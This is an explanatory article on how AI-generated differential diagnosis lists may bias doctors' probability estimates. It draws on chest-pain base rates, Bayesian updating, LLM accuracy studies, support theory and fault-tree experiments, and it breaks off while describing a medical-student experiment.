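# How AI-generated differential diagnosis lists change clinicians' probability judgments

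## Differential diagnosis, probability and the software that writes the list

A differential diagnosis is the set of conditions that could explain a patient's findings, usually listed in order of likelihood. Doctors form one, often without writing it down, whenever a symptom has several possible causes, and they use it to decide what to ask, what to examine and which tests to order. Software has produced such lists since the 1970s, and general-purpose language models now produce one for any doctor who types in a case. Researchers want to know whether reading an AI-generated list leads doctors to overestimate the likelihood of the diagnoses on it and overlook those left off.

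In *Cognitive Errors in the Diagnostic Process*, a draft textbook chapter, Newman and Kohn (2018) write that doctors form their own initial list of three to five candidate diseases within the first five minutes. They cite an older experiment with simulated cases in which physicians who had the correct diagnosis on their initial list solved the case 96% of the time, compared with 14% for those who did not. Some of that gap probably reflects easier cases and better doctors, but an early omission is clearly hard to correct.

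### A man with chest pain

When a middle-aged man sees his general practitioner (GP) about chest pain, the best guide to the cause, before he says anything more, is how common each cause is among men like him. In *Gender differences in presentation and diagnosis of chest pain in primary care*, Bösner, Haasenritter and colleagues (2009) followed 1,212 patients with chest pain, aged 35 and over, from 74 German GPs for six months. A panel then decided on one cause for each patient's pain. The causes among the 534 men were as follows.

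| Cause of the pain | Share of men |
|---|---|
| Chest wall syndrome (muscles, ribs and joints) | 44.0% |
| Coronary heart disease | 17.2% |
| Upper respiratory infection | 9.0% |
| Psychogenic disorder | 7.3% |
| Injury | 5.1% |
| Acid reflux | 3.2% |
| Pneumonia or pleurisy | 3.0% |
| Chronic obstructive lung disease or asthma | 2.4% |
| Benign stomach problem | 1.3% |
| Other | 7.5% |

The 17.2% for coronary heart disease is this man's pre-test probability, meaning the probability before some new piece of information arrives. (A "test" in this sense can be a question or a physical sign as well as a scan.) Now he mentions that the pain gets worse with exercise. Bösner and colleagues calculated a likelihood ratio of 2.89 for that finding: it is 2.89 times as common in men whose pain comes from coronary disease as in the other men. To update, one converts the probability to odds, multiplies,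 and converts back:

- odds before: 0.172 / 0.828 = 0.208
- odds after: 0.208 × 2.89 = 0.600
- probability after: 0.600 / 1.600 = 0.375

His post-test probability is 37.5%. If he had said that exercise made no difference, the likelihood ratio would have been 0.63 and the post-test probability 11.6%. Either probability can serve as the pre-test probability for the next finding, but Newman and Kohn caution that the likelihood ratio for a second finding may depend on the first, unless the two are independent both among patients with the disease and among patients without it.

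Each man in the table has exactly one entry, so the causes are mutually exclusive, and with "other" included they cover every case. Their probabilities must therefore sum to 100% both before and after the question about exercise. Coronary disease has gained about 20 points, so the remaining categories together have lost about 20. "Other" is the residual category, which groups everything not named on the list into one possibility with its own probability. It is easy to overlook, but here it includes more of the men than pneumonia, pleurisy, asthma and chronic lung disease combined.

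The 100% rule is harder to apply to real patients because they can have two diseases at once. A man may have both narrowed coronary arteries and a strained chest muscle, so the probabilities of "has coronary disease" and "has a muscle strain" can correctly add up to more than 100%. The German panel avoided this problem by naming the most likely cause of the pain, whatever else the patient had. An experimenter who wants to use the rule to check doctors' judgment also has to word the question so that only one diagnosis can be the right answer.

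Starting probabilities also depend on the clinical setting, so the same symptoms justify a different ranking of diagnoses in each one. Haasenritter, Biroga and colleagues (2015) reviewed 11 studies in *Causes of chest pain in primary care*, and coronary disease accounted for 9.7% to 14.8% of cases in the sounder studies. In their earlier review, which mostly covered hospital clinics and emergency departments, the median prevalence of stable coronary disease was 52%.

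A new finding can add diagnoses to the list as well as change the probabilities of those already on it. Willis (2026), in *Information theory and diagnostic reasoning in primary care*, treats the differential as a probability distribution and describes a feverish child with a seemingly viral rash. Mottled skin on the child's legs makes serious bacterial infection more likely, and it may also lead the GP to think of diagnoses that had not come up before. Some probability then moves from the residual category of unlisted diagnoses to a newly named one.

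Doctors act on probabilities well short of certainty. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* (De Alencastro, Locatelli and colleagues, 2020) describes two cut-offs. Below the test threshold, a disease is too unlikely to justify testing, and above the treatment threshold, it is likely enough to treat without further tests. The thresholds depend on how much harm each kind of error does. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) restates a 1975 formula in which treatment is justified when the probability of disease exceeds 1 / (1 + r), where r is the harm of failing to treat a sick patient divided by the harm of treating a well one. The threshold is 20% if a miss is four times as bad as a needless treatment, and 5% if it is nineteen times as bad.

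*2024 European Society of Cardiology guidelines* (Hirsch, Baur and colleagues, 2026) summarises the probability thresholds for testing patients with stable chest pain. CT angiography, a scan of the coronary arteries, suits patients whose probability of obstructed arteries is above 5% and up to 50%. Stress imaging covers the range above 15% and up to 85%, and the guideline recommends invasive angiography above 85%. Doctors should consider deferring further tests when the likelihood is very low, according to *Great debate*, a published exchange about the guideline's probability model. That model has its own inputs (age, sex, symptoms and risk factors), so the German figures do not transfer exactly, but 11.6%, 17.2% and 37.5% all fall in the range for a CT scan. A doctor could therefore be wrong by a factor of three and still order the same first test, whereas near 5% an error of two percentage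 points can decide whether the patient has a scan at all.

### What doctors estimate without software

Doctors' probability estimates are poor even without AI, and any claim that an AI list distorts them needs to account for this baseline. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, surveyed 553 American primary care practitioners, about half of them physicians still in training. The practitioners read short patient cases and estimated the probability of a disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. One case was a 43-year-old woman with atypical chest pain, no risk factors and a normal electrocardiogram. The median estimate of the chance that too little blood was reaching her heart muscle was 10%, while the evidence supports 1% to 4.4%. After a positive exercise stress test,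 the median rose to 70%, compared with 2% to 11% based on the evidence, and 78% of the practitioners said they would treat her. For a patient with suspected pneumonia, the median estimate before testing was 80%, while the evidence supports 25% to 42%.

Respondents did no better on a purely arithmetic question. They had to give the chance that someone with a positive test result has a disease, given that the disease affects 1 person in 1,000 and the test detects every case but also gives a false positive in 5% of healthy people. The median answer was 95%, but the correct answer is 2%.

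*Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* (Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues, 2024) reports face-to-face interviews in Istanbul in which 414 family physicians answered adapted versions of these questions. Their median pre-test estimate for breast cancer in a woman without symptoms was 10%, while the evidence-based figure was 0.2%. Their estimates were closest to the evidence for COVID-19 (80% before testing, against 56%), which the researchers attributed to regular updates from the health ministry. The median answer to the arithmetic question was again 95%.

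Overestimation is common but not universal. De Alencastro and colleagues tested Swiss and American GPs and found that 61% of their estimates for appendicitis were too low, while 39% of their estimates for streptococcal sore throat were too high. The 61% deserves some caution because the probability ranges used to judge the estimates overlap for neighbouring appendicitis scores. The GPs' choices about testing and treatment still mostly agreed with recommendations.

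Doctors also disagree with one another, and their probabilities often don't add up to 100%. In *Probabilistic reasoning and clinical decision-making*, Cahan, Gilon and colleagues (2003) asked 84 doctors to estimate the probability of each diagnosis in one chest-pain case. The totals averaged 137% and ranged from 44% to 290%, with 65% of the doctors exceeding 100%. Support theory, which holds that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, predicts such inflated totals. According to Newman and Kohn, the diagnoses were supposed to be mutually exclusive, and individual estimates for active coronary disease ranged from 1% to 99%.

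Nixon and colleagues object that physicians in such surveys who give a number for a dangerous disease may be reporting their readiness to act, which properly takes into account the harm of a miss, rather than their belief. They assumed that Morgan's practitioners knew the true probabilities and calculated how many times worse than overtreatment a miss would have to be to produce the answers given. The ratios were 15.8 for pneumonia, 16.7 for breast cancer and 21.4 for coronary disease. An older study of physicians' attitudes to pneumonia implied a ratio of 14.7, which is close to the first figure and gives their explanation some support. Newman and Kohn also suspect that clinicians asked for a probability usually respond with "their level of concern".

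This objection is plausible for the pre-test figures but less so for the updating. In the formula that Nixon and colleagues use, the cost ratio multiplies the odds before and after the test by the same factor, so dividing the second by the first should give the test's true likelihood ratio. For urine cultures, the practitioners' answers implied a ratio of 9.0, which matches the evidence. For the exercise stress test, their answers implied 21, while the evidence gives 2.0 to 2.7. Unless a miss seemed eight to ten times as costly once the result came back positive, those practitioners overestimated the strength of the test. Fear of a miss also does not obviously explain an answer of 95% to an arithmetic question that involves no patient. The objection does apply to experiments with AI, where a doctor who gives a higher number after reading a list could be more convinced of the diagnosis or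 more worried about missing it.

### How software writes the list

Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted proposed in 1959 that computers could help with diagnosis by applying Bayes' theorem, the updating rule used above for the man with chest pain. Early programs were limited to narrow problems. In 1972, F. T. de Dombal's group reported that its program for abdominal pain was right in 91.8% of cases, compared with 79.6% for the most senior clinician who saw the patient. INTERNIST-1, begun at the University of Pittsburgh that same year, was designed to cover all of internal medicine. For each disease, its builders recorded how often a finding occurs and how strongly that finding suggests the disease.

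DXplain, which Massachusetts General Hospital has developed since the mid-1980s, works similarly and now covers 2,690 diseases and 6,175 findings. The doctor enters findings, and the program ranks the diseases that fit them and suggests further findings that would support or rule out the top-ranked ones. Isabel, begun in 1999 for children's diseases and later extended to adults, accepts a pasted case description and searches medical texts for diseases that match. Neither had much effect on everyday practice. A doctor had to suspect they needed help with a case and then find the time to type it in.

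A language model generates the list as text, one word after another, from patterns in its training data rather than from a table of diseases and findings, so the list depends on the prompt. The prompt in *Large Language Models for Rare Disease Diagnosis at the Undiagnosed Diseases Network* (2025), for example, included a request for "the most plausible and specific disease diagnoses" and an instruction to start with genetic hypotheses. A GP assessing a patient with chest pain would need to give the model quite different instructions.

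The lists vary in length. In *Evaluation of large language models as a diagnostic aid*, Ríos-Hoyo, Shan and colleagues (2024) used 75 published cases from Massachusetts General Hospital and counted an average of 30 diagnoses per case from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and about 15 from its successor, GPT-4. The physicians who had discussed the cases averaged about 17. A longer list is more likely to include the right answer, but it also gives the reader more wrong ones to investigate. Order also matters, because readers will normally assume the first entry is the most likely. Language models can also add reasons for each entry, and a percentage if the user asks for one, though whether those percentages are reliable is a separate question. A list made up only of named diseases, however long, omits the residual category and so gives it no probability.

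### How good the lists are

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) is the widest recent comparison. It tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case went in steps from differential to tests to final diagnosis to management, with select-all-that-apply questions at each step. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, announced that every model reached a correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when given all the information. Medical Economics' *Can AI think like a physician?* (2026) reported a failure rate of more than 80% on the differential.

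Rao and colleagues arrived at the 80% figure by counting a question as failed unless the model chose every correct option and no incorrect one. A model that named five of six accepted diagnoses failed, and so did a model that named all six and added an incorrect seventh. The figure therefore doesn't estimate how often an AI list leaves out the disease the patient has. The gap between differential and final-diagnosis questions looks smaller on the study's accuracy measure, where the models' overall averages ran from 0.81 to 0.90. Differential questions scored 8 points below the reference type of question, and final-diagnosis questions scored 13 points above it. The differential was the weakest step by either measure.

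The researchers left optional reasoning settings and web search off, which probably lowered the scores, but the cases are public and may have been in the training data, which would raise them. The analyses ended in December 2025, so they don't cover models released since then. No doctors answered the same questions, so the results cannot show that doctors would have done better. Marc Succi, the corresponding author, told Medical Economics that differentials had improved little since the team's first study with these questions, in February 2023.

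*Comparison of Frontier Open-Source and Proprietary Large Language Models for Complex Diagnoses* (2025) measures more directly how often lists are incomplete, meaning that they omit the correct diagnosis. On 70 difficult cases, Meta's Llama 3.1 included the final diagnosis in 70% of its lists and ranked it first in 41%, while GPT-4 included it in 64% and ranked it first in 37%. About a third of the lists were thus incomplete. Both models are now old and the cases were chosen for their difficulty, so the rate is presumably lower for current models on ordinary patients.

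Lists also become more accurate as results come in, but doctors need them most at the start. In *Comparative analysis of large language models in clinical diagnosis* (2025), which covers 104 complex cases, the best model's leading diagnosis was right 42% of the time at first presentation and 56% once it had basic laboratory and imaging results.

### Names for the errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output without enough checking. A clinician makes a commission error by adopting an incorrect diagnosis that the software suggested, and an omission error by failing to adopt a correct one that it suggested.

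Suppose the man with chest pain has a pulmonary embolism, a clot in an artery of the lung, and the AI lists coronary disease, reflux and pulmonary embolism, in that order. A doctor who reads the list and settles on a muscle strain has made an omission error. A doctor who picks coronary disease has adopted a wrong suggestion and passed over the right one, which fits both definitions. This overlap cannot occur when the AI gives a single recommendation, which is one reason error counts from the two formats are hard to compare.

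If pulmonary embolism is missing from the list, the list is incomplete, which is a fault in the software's output that exists before any doctor reads it. A doctor who then diagnoses coronary disease has made a commission error. A doctor who diagnoses a muscle strain is also wrong, but has not made an omission error, because the software offered no correct diagnosis to adopt.

Researchers often report adherence, the share of cases in which the clinician's diagnosis matches the software's. High adherence alone does not show automation bias, since the clinician and the software may have reached the same answer independently. The aim is calibrated reliance, which means following the software when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. The term "calibration" on its own refers to how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur.

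Anchoring means keeping a judgment too close to a value or hypothesis met earlier. The anchor may be the first entry on an AI list, or it may be the doctor's own first idea, which reduces the software's influence. Even an uninformative anchor can shift an estimate. In an experiment that Newman and Kohn describe, family physicians read about a 32-year-old woman with a cough, mild fever and chest pain on breathing. Half first judged whether her chance of pulmonary embolism was above or below 1%, and the other half judged whether it was above or below 90%. The first group then estimated the chance at 23% on average and the second at 53%. The higher estimates did not make physicians readier to test and treat; if anything, the 1% group was slightly readier to do so.

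## How naming a possibility changes its judged probability

Support theory, which comes from Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's paper *Support Theory* (1994), is the main reason to expect that a list of diagnoses will change a doctor's judgment even when the list adds no information about the patient. The theory predicts that the probabilities people assign to separate diagnoses will add up to more than 100%. When 84 doctors judged one chest-pain case, their totals averaged 137%.

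### Support theory

In standard probability theory a probability belongs to an event, and the wording makes no difference. "An accidental death" and "a death from a road crash, drowning, electrocution or some other accident" describe the same event, so they must have the same probability. Tversky and Koehler attached judged probabilities to descriptions instead. Each description has a certain amount of support, written s, which is the strength of the evidence that a person sees for it. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is A's share of the combined support:

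P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Support has no units. Judged probability depends only on the ratio of the support values, so if s(A) is three times s(B), the judged probability of A is 75%.

The theory then makes an assumption about detail. Suppose that a broad category A consists of two parts, B and C, which cannot both be true. Naming the parts gives the category at least as much support as its general name does, and usually more:

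s(A) ≤ s(B) + s(C)

Replacing a category with its named members in this way is called unpacking. LeBlanc (1996) retells one of Tversky and Koehler's examples in *The Effects of Manipulating the Degree of Belief in a Diagnostic Hypothesis*. People estimated a 58% chance that a randomly chosen death in the previous year had a natural cause. When the question mentioned heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the figure was 73%. Unpacking the alternative to a hypothesis also raises support for that alternative, which lowers the judged probability of the hypothesis.

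Under the formula, the shares of support for two descriptions that cover everything always add up to 100%. With more than two possibilities, the total can differ from 100%. Suppose a symptom has four equally plausible causes, each with a support of 10, and people are asked about each in turn against "some other cause". The other three causes would have a combined support of 30 if the question named them, but might have only 20 when lumped together. Each cause then gets 10 / (10 + 20), or 33%, and the four answers total 133%. Psychologists call this subadditivity, because the whole category gets less than the sum of its parts. In the opposite pattern, superadditivity, naming the parts lowers the probability of the whole.

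According to *Support Theory*, subadditivity is stronger when people judge probabilities than when they judge frequencies, and it increases with evidence that is compatible with the hypotheses. A symptom that fits many diseases, such as fatigue, should therefore push the sum of a doctor's probabilities further above 100% than a symptom that fits only one.

### A list that grows from two diagnoses to five

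Suppose the doctor of the man with chest pain first sees a list of two diagnoses, chest wall syndrome and coronary disease, followed by "something else". A second version of the list also names acid reflux, pulmonary embolism and pneumonia. The doctor knows that only one answer can be right. The support values below are invented.

| Possibility | Support, short list | Judged probability | Support, long list | Judged probability |
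|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest wall syndrome | 40 | 40.0% | 40 | 30.8% |
| Coronary disease | 30 | 30.0% | 30 | 23.1% |
| Acid reflux | | | 15 | 11.5% |
| Pulmonary embolism | | | 15 | 11.5% |
| Pneumonia | | | 10 | 7.7% |
| Something else | 30 | 30.0% | 20 | 15.4% |
| Total | 100 | 100% | 130 | 100% |

On the short list, everything except the first two diagnoses has a support of 30. On the long list, the same set of diseases has a support of 60 because the list names three of them. The set's judged probability rises from 30% to 46.2%, and that of coronary disease falls from 30% to 23.1%, although the doctor has learned nothing new about the man. Chest wall syndrome and coronary disease keep their ratio of four to three because the support for each is unchanged.

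Shortening the list has the opposite effect. A doctor who would have given coronary disease 23% with all five diagnoses listed gives it 30% when three of the others are grouped under "something else". Which list produces better estimates depends on how common the diseases really are, so it can't be determined from support theory alone. A long list full of rare conditions could easily make a doctor's probabilities worse.

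### Tests on doctors and medical students

*Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, including Tversky, 1995) reports four experiments that tested these predictions. None of the experiments involved software. The first is the closest to the example above.

Fifty-nine house officers (hospital doctors still in training) at Stanford University read about a 22-year-old actress with 12 hours of pain in her lower right abdomen, whose last period was four weeks earlier. Half, chosen at random, gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy (a pregnancy outside the womb) and "none of the above". The other half did the same for a list that also named appendicitis, pyelonephritis (a kidney infection) and pelvic inflammatory disease. Everyone knew that the patient had only one condition and that their answers should total 100%.

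The doctors gave an average of 50% to everything outside the two shared diagnoses when they saw the short list, and 69% when they saw the long one. Their estimate for gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.005).

The possibilities outside the two shared diagnoses had as much support as those diagnoses with the short list, and 2.2 times as much (69 / 31) with the long one. By subtraction, the probability of ectopic pregnancy was about 19% with the short list and 15% with the long one. This doesn't quite fit the simplest version of the theory, in which both diagnoses should shrink by the same proportion, to about 19% for gastroenteritis and 12% for ectopic pregnancy. Instead, gastroenteritis lost half its probability and ectopic pregnancy about a fifth. The doctors may have been reluctant to downgrade the more dangerous diagnosis, or they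 may have used gastroenteritis as a loose label for abdominal trouble until they saw better ones. Averages from two separate groups of about 30 people can't show which explanation is right.

The short list also happened to leave out appendicitis, one of the first diagnoses a doctor would normally consider for pain in that spot. Doctors who saw this list could count appendicitis under "none of the above", and many presumably did, but without giving it its full probability. Because the actress was fictional, there was no correct answer, so the experiment measured how much the doctors' judgments depended on the list, not how accurate they were.

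Redelmeier and colleagues offer two explanations for why unpacking works. The memory explanation is that a longer list reminds doctors of diseases they had overlooked. The attention explanation is that doctors had already thought of the diseases, but seeing them named makes them more prominent, so they seem more likely. The actress's case fits either explanation. But if memory were the only cause, the effect should disappear when there is nothing to forget.

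The second experiment covers that situation. Fifty-two expert physicians at Tel Aviv University read about a 67-year-old retired farmer in hospital with a heart attack and no complications. Each judged the probability of just one outcome:

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dying during this admission | 14% |
| Surviving the admission but dying within a year | 26% |
| Living more than one year but less than ten | 55% |
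| Surviving for more than ten years | 69% |

The farmer can have only one of these outcomes, yet their average probabilities total 164%, with a 95% confidence interval from 134% to 194%. Each physician answered only one question, so none contradicted themselves, and the excess appears only when the four groups' averages are added. All four averages were higher than the frequencies in the medical literature. Forgetting the other outcomes is a poor explanation, because a cardiologist asked about survival beyond ten years hardly needs a reminder that the man might die sooner. More likely, the question directed attention to one stretch of time and left the rest grouped as a single alternative.

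To test whether people simply overestimate whatever they are asked about, Redelmeier and colleagues gave the farmer's case to 149 fourth-year medical students at the University of Toronto. Half estimated the probability that he would survive his time in hospital, and half the probability that he would die there. The averages were 78% and 21%, which total 99% (95% confidence interval 94% to 104%). A general tendency to overestimate would have pushed the total above 100% here too. The result is what support theory predicts for two possibilities, because death and survival are each other's obvious alternative and neither question left any possibilities in a vague remainder. The comparison with Tel Aviv is a little weaker because the participants were students, not experts.

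In the fourth experiment, another 148 Toronto students made a decision instead of giving a number. They read about a 43-year-old journalist with a fever and a two-day headache. She had had lupus, an autoimmune disease, for 15 years and took steroids for it. She didn't look sick, and the area over her frontal sinuses was tender. For half the students, the case ended with a remark that many diagnoses were possible, including sinusitis. For the others, the remark also mentioned inflamed blood vessels in the brain, lupus affecting the brain, an infection inside the skull and a subdural haematoma (bleeding between the brain and the skull). A CT scan of the head was recommended by 32% of the students who saw all five diagnoses, compared with 20% of those who saw only sinusitis (p < 0.05).

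Sinusitis doesn't normally require a CT scan, but a doctor might well want one for the other four conditions. The students didn't state probabilities, so some may have ordered the scan because the longer remark reminded them of what they could miss, without thinking those conditions much more likely. The difference matters little for the patient, since she has the scan either way.

### Whether a name is a hint

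These doctors and students could reasonably have taken a question about a particular diagnosis as a sign that it was not far-fetched, since people who ask about a diagnosis usually have a reason. Redelmeier and colleagues accepted that such beliefs may contribute to the effect but gave three reasons why they cannot fully explain it. First, if the question worked as a hint, asking about death and asking about survival should each have raised the estimate, pushing the total above 100%, but the total was 99%. Second, the physicians in Tel Aviv knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes, so they had little reason to read anything into the one they were given. Third, the effect has also appeared in non-medical experiments whose participants knew that their hypothesis had been chosen at random.

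Those replies are convincing for the probability judgments but don't address the CT scan. A student who reads that a subdural haematoma is possible may well take it as advice from the person who wrote the case. The remark about "many diagnoses" makes the two versions logically equivalent, but not equally informative about what the writer had in mind.

If an AI program's list usually includes the right diagnosis, a doctor has good reason to raise the probability of the diseases listed and lower the probability of the others. So a change in the doctor's estimates after reading the list isn't by itself evidence of bias. Only the part of the change that goes beyond what the program's accuracy justifies counts as an effect of naming.

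### A car that will not start

Engineers, like doctors, rely on lists of possible causes. They use fault trees, diagrams of the ways a system can fail, with a branch for each type of fault. In a 1978 paper, *Fault trees: sensitivity of estimated failure probabilities to problem representation*, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when such a diagram lacks whole branches. They described the experiments again in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980).

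Their diagram showed why a car might fail to start, with six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". College students imagined 100 trips delayed by a starting failure and estimated how many delays each branch caused, with the numbers adding up to 100. One group saw the full diagram, and two groups saw versions with three branches removed. The researchers warned everyone in the instructions that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

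| Branch | Full tree (93 students) | First pruned tree (29 students) | Second pruned tree (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | removed |
| Starting system | 19.5% | removed | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | removed | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | removed |
| Mischief | 5.1% | removed | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
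| "All other problems" if students had allowed for the missing branches | | 46.8% | 61.1% |

Students who saw the full tree attributed 39% of failures to the three branches missing from the first pruned tree. If students who saw the pruned tree had fully allowed for those branches, their estimate for "all other problems" would have risen by that amount, from 7.8% to 46.8%. It rose to 14.0%, so only about 16% of the missing probability went to that category. For the second pruned tree, the proportion was 28%. The rest went to the remaining branches. On the first pruned tree, the estimates for battery, fuel and engine faults each grew by a factor of 1.5 to 1.6, close to the uniform growth that support theory predicts when alternatives are not listed.

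A second study replicated this and also found that people who saw a pruned tree thought a car was less likely to fail to start in the first place.

Slovic and colleagues repeated the experiment with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average. Thirteen of them saw the full tree and gave "all other problems" 6.0%. Sixteen saw the first pruned tree and gave it 21.5%, when 44.1% would have been consistent with the first group's answers. The researchers concluded that experts were almost as insensitive to the omissions as ordinary people, which seems a little harsh. The mechanics moved less than half of the missing probability to "all other problems", but their share, about 41%, was higher than the students' 16%. With groups this small, the difference could be partly luck.

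The original fault tree paper also found that presenting the same information as two branches instead of one made that type of fault seem more important. Adding more detail to the tree had only small effects. A list of diagnoses can similarly have a single entry for coronary disease, with angina and heart attack mentioned beneath it, or list angina and heart attack as separate entries. Separate entries should make coronary disease look more likely.

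### Why the residual category stays small

Later researchers proposed several reasons for the low estimates people gave to "all other problems". In 1988 Edward Hirt and John Castellan argued that people may redefine the remaining categories. Someone who sees no branch for the starting system may count a worn starter motor as a kind of battery problem, so they have still considered the fault, but under another heading. Diagnoses can overlap in the same way. A doctor whose list has "chest wall syndrome" but no "rib fracture" might include a cracked rib under the first, and so would not have neglected it.

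Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people underestimate a fault tree's residual category. The first was availability, meaning that people have trouble thinking of causes the tree doesn't show. The second, which is close to Hirt and Castellan's proposal, was ambiguity about which branch a cause belongs to. The third was credibility, meaning that people may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important, and so reasonably infer that the residual category is small. Russo and Kolzow varied the credibility of the cover story, and they separately measured which causes people could generate and how they sorted them. Availability was a broad problem, and ambiguity added to the underestimation wherever a tree's designers had left the branches ambiguous. Credibility caused none of the underestimation, even though participants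 had clear expectations of what a credible tree looks like.

This is further evidence that the effect is not just a reasonable response to a hint, though the finding may not fully apply to AI. A doctor who has used a diagnostic program for months has a much firmer opinion of its completeness than a student has of a diagram in a psychology experiment, and that opinion could affect the probability the doctor gives to diseases the program doesn't list.

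Craig Fox and Robert Clemen described a different mechanism in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005). They found that people's probability judgments are biased towards an equal share for each category in the question, so dividing the same possibilities differently changes the answers. This effect is called partition dependence. Fox and Clemen suggest that people start by giving every category the same probability and then don't adjust enough for what they know. The starting value works rather like a numerical anchor, but it comes from the number of categories and nobody has to mention it.

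A later paper, *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, models a judgment as a combination of the support for an event and a prior belief of this kind. A simplified version shows how it works. Let n be the number of categories, e the probability that the evidence alone would suggest and w the weight of the pull towards equal shares:

judged probability = w × (1/n) + (1 − w) × e

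Suppose a doctor's evidence puts coronary disease at 40%, and w, the weight given to an even split across the n categories, is 0.3. If the question is only whether the patient has coronary disease, n is 2 and the judged probability is 43%. With two named diagnoses and a residual category, n is 3 and the judged probability is 38%. With five named diagnoses and a residual category, n is 6 and it is 33%. The residual category counts as one category however many diseases it contains. The judged probability falls as more diagnoses are named, even though the doctor hasn't remembered or noticed anything new.

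Some of the Stanford figures are very close to an equal split of probability among the listed categories. The short list had three categories, so an equal share would have been 33%, and gastroenteritis got 31%. The long list had six, so an equal share would have been 17%, and gastroenteritis got 16%. The four long-list categories other than the two diagnoses on both lists would have got 67% in total, and they got 69%. The other short-list figures fit badly. The residual category got 50% and ectopic pregnancy about 19%, rather than 33% each, so the doctors clearly used some medical knowledge. The experiment can't show how much of the shift came from reminding doctors of appendicitis and how much from a tendency to split probability equally.

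Partition dependence explains the Tel Aviv result less well. A physician who judges a single outcome faces two categories, the outcome and everything else, so partition dependence would move the estimate towards 50%. That would raise the estimates for early death, but it would not raise the estimate for surviving more than ten years to 69%, above the published frequency, unless the physicians were already too optimistic. The fault trees also show that the effect is only partial, because the students gave the battery more than three times as much probability as the engine when each had its own branch.

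### When naming examples lowers the probability

Under support theory, naming possibilities within a category can increase the category's support or leave it unchanged, but never reduce it. Several later experiments contradict this. *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2004) compared broad descriptions, such as doing business with "a European country", with descriptions that also gave examples, such as "England, France, or some other European country". Typical examples made no difference, but atypical ones lowered the judged probability, even though a category that still includes everything it did before cannot become less probable.

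In a review of the evidence, *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, by Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai, reports that people in that research thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from "a disease". Sloman's team proposed that this happens because people interpret the descriptions narrowly. On this account, people who read "a disease" think of typical causes of death such as cancer and heart disease, while people who read the longer version think mainly of its three examples instead. If those examples have less support than the typical causes, the judged probability falls.

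An earlier experiment tested whether having an example in mind is enough to change people's probability judgments. In *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001) gave 162 first-year students in Britain and the United States a set of short descriptions, including one of Sarah, a cheerful eight-year-old who loves playing with her stuffed animals. Some students estimated how likely she was to hate some types of pets, as opposed to loving all of them. Others answered the same question with an example added, either tarantulas (which she might well hate) or horses (which she probably wouldn't). Two further groups answered the question without an example, after spending a minute memorising a list of words that included "tarantulas" or "horses".

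| Version of the question | Average probability |
|---|---|
| No example | 56.2% |
| Representative example in the question | 57.3% |
| Unrepresentative example in the question | 44.6% |
| Representative example memorised beforehand | 55.1% |
| Unrepresentative example memorised beforehand | 55.0% |

Only the unrepresentative examples in the question made a clear difference, lowering the average by more than 11 points. Memorising the words had no effect. This counts against a simple version of the memory account, in which anything that brings an example to mind should change the judgment. However, the students judged everyday categories, with only a handful of descriptions per person, and none was trying to work out a cause from evidence.

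Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski suggest that people combine support differently depending on how they are judging. When people think about frequencies, they add up the support for each member of a category, so more members can only raise the total. When they judge by resemblance, they seem to take an average, so a poor match lowers the support for the category. Doctors do both, because they compare a patient with their picture of a typical case and also know that some diseases are more common than others.

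In six studies, reported in *Unpacking Unpacking*, Redden and Frederick (2011) found that extra detail often made an event seem less likely, especially when people could easily think of the details anyway. The longer description was harder to take in, and people treated that difficulty as a sign that the event was improbable. *Diversity Effects*, which covers four experiments with 1,115 participants, found that the mix of examples also mattered. Italians gave higher probabilities overall when the examples were varied, as in a business trip to "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki or some other European city", than when they were alike, as in Warsaw, Budapest and Prague. By that logic, a list with a heart condition, a lung condition and a stomach condition would give a doctor a fuller picture of what else might be wrong than a list of three heart conditions, though none of those experiments involved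 diagnosing patients.

The form of the answer probably explains much of the disagreement with Redelmeier. The Stanford doctors gave each diagnosis its own number, so even an unlikely one could only add to the total for its category. The students who read about Sarah gave one number for a whole description, so an odd example could make the whole description seem less likely. A doctor who rates each entry on an AI list is answering as the Stanford doctors did. A doctor who reads five entries and then considers whether it could be something other than a heart attack is answering more like the students, and three far-fetched alternatives on the list might make that doctor more confident of a heart attack.

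### A leading diagnosis that alternatives did not weaken

LeBlanc found something similar in a master's thesis at McMaster University, in which 58 medical students looked at photographs of 16 patients. One group read a short history of each patient with one suggested diagnosis, which was always correct. A second group read the same history with five suggestions, including the correct one. For a man who was vomiting blood, the first group considered only stomach cancer, while the second also considered liver cancer, gastric ulcers, oesophageal varices (swollen veins in the gullet) and lung cancer. A third group came up with its own diagnoses. The students rated how likely each diagnosis was on a scale from 1 to 7.

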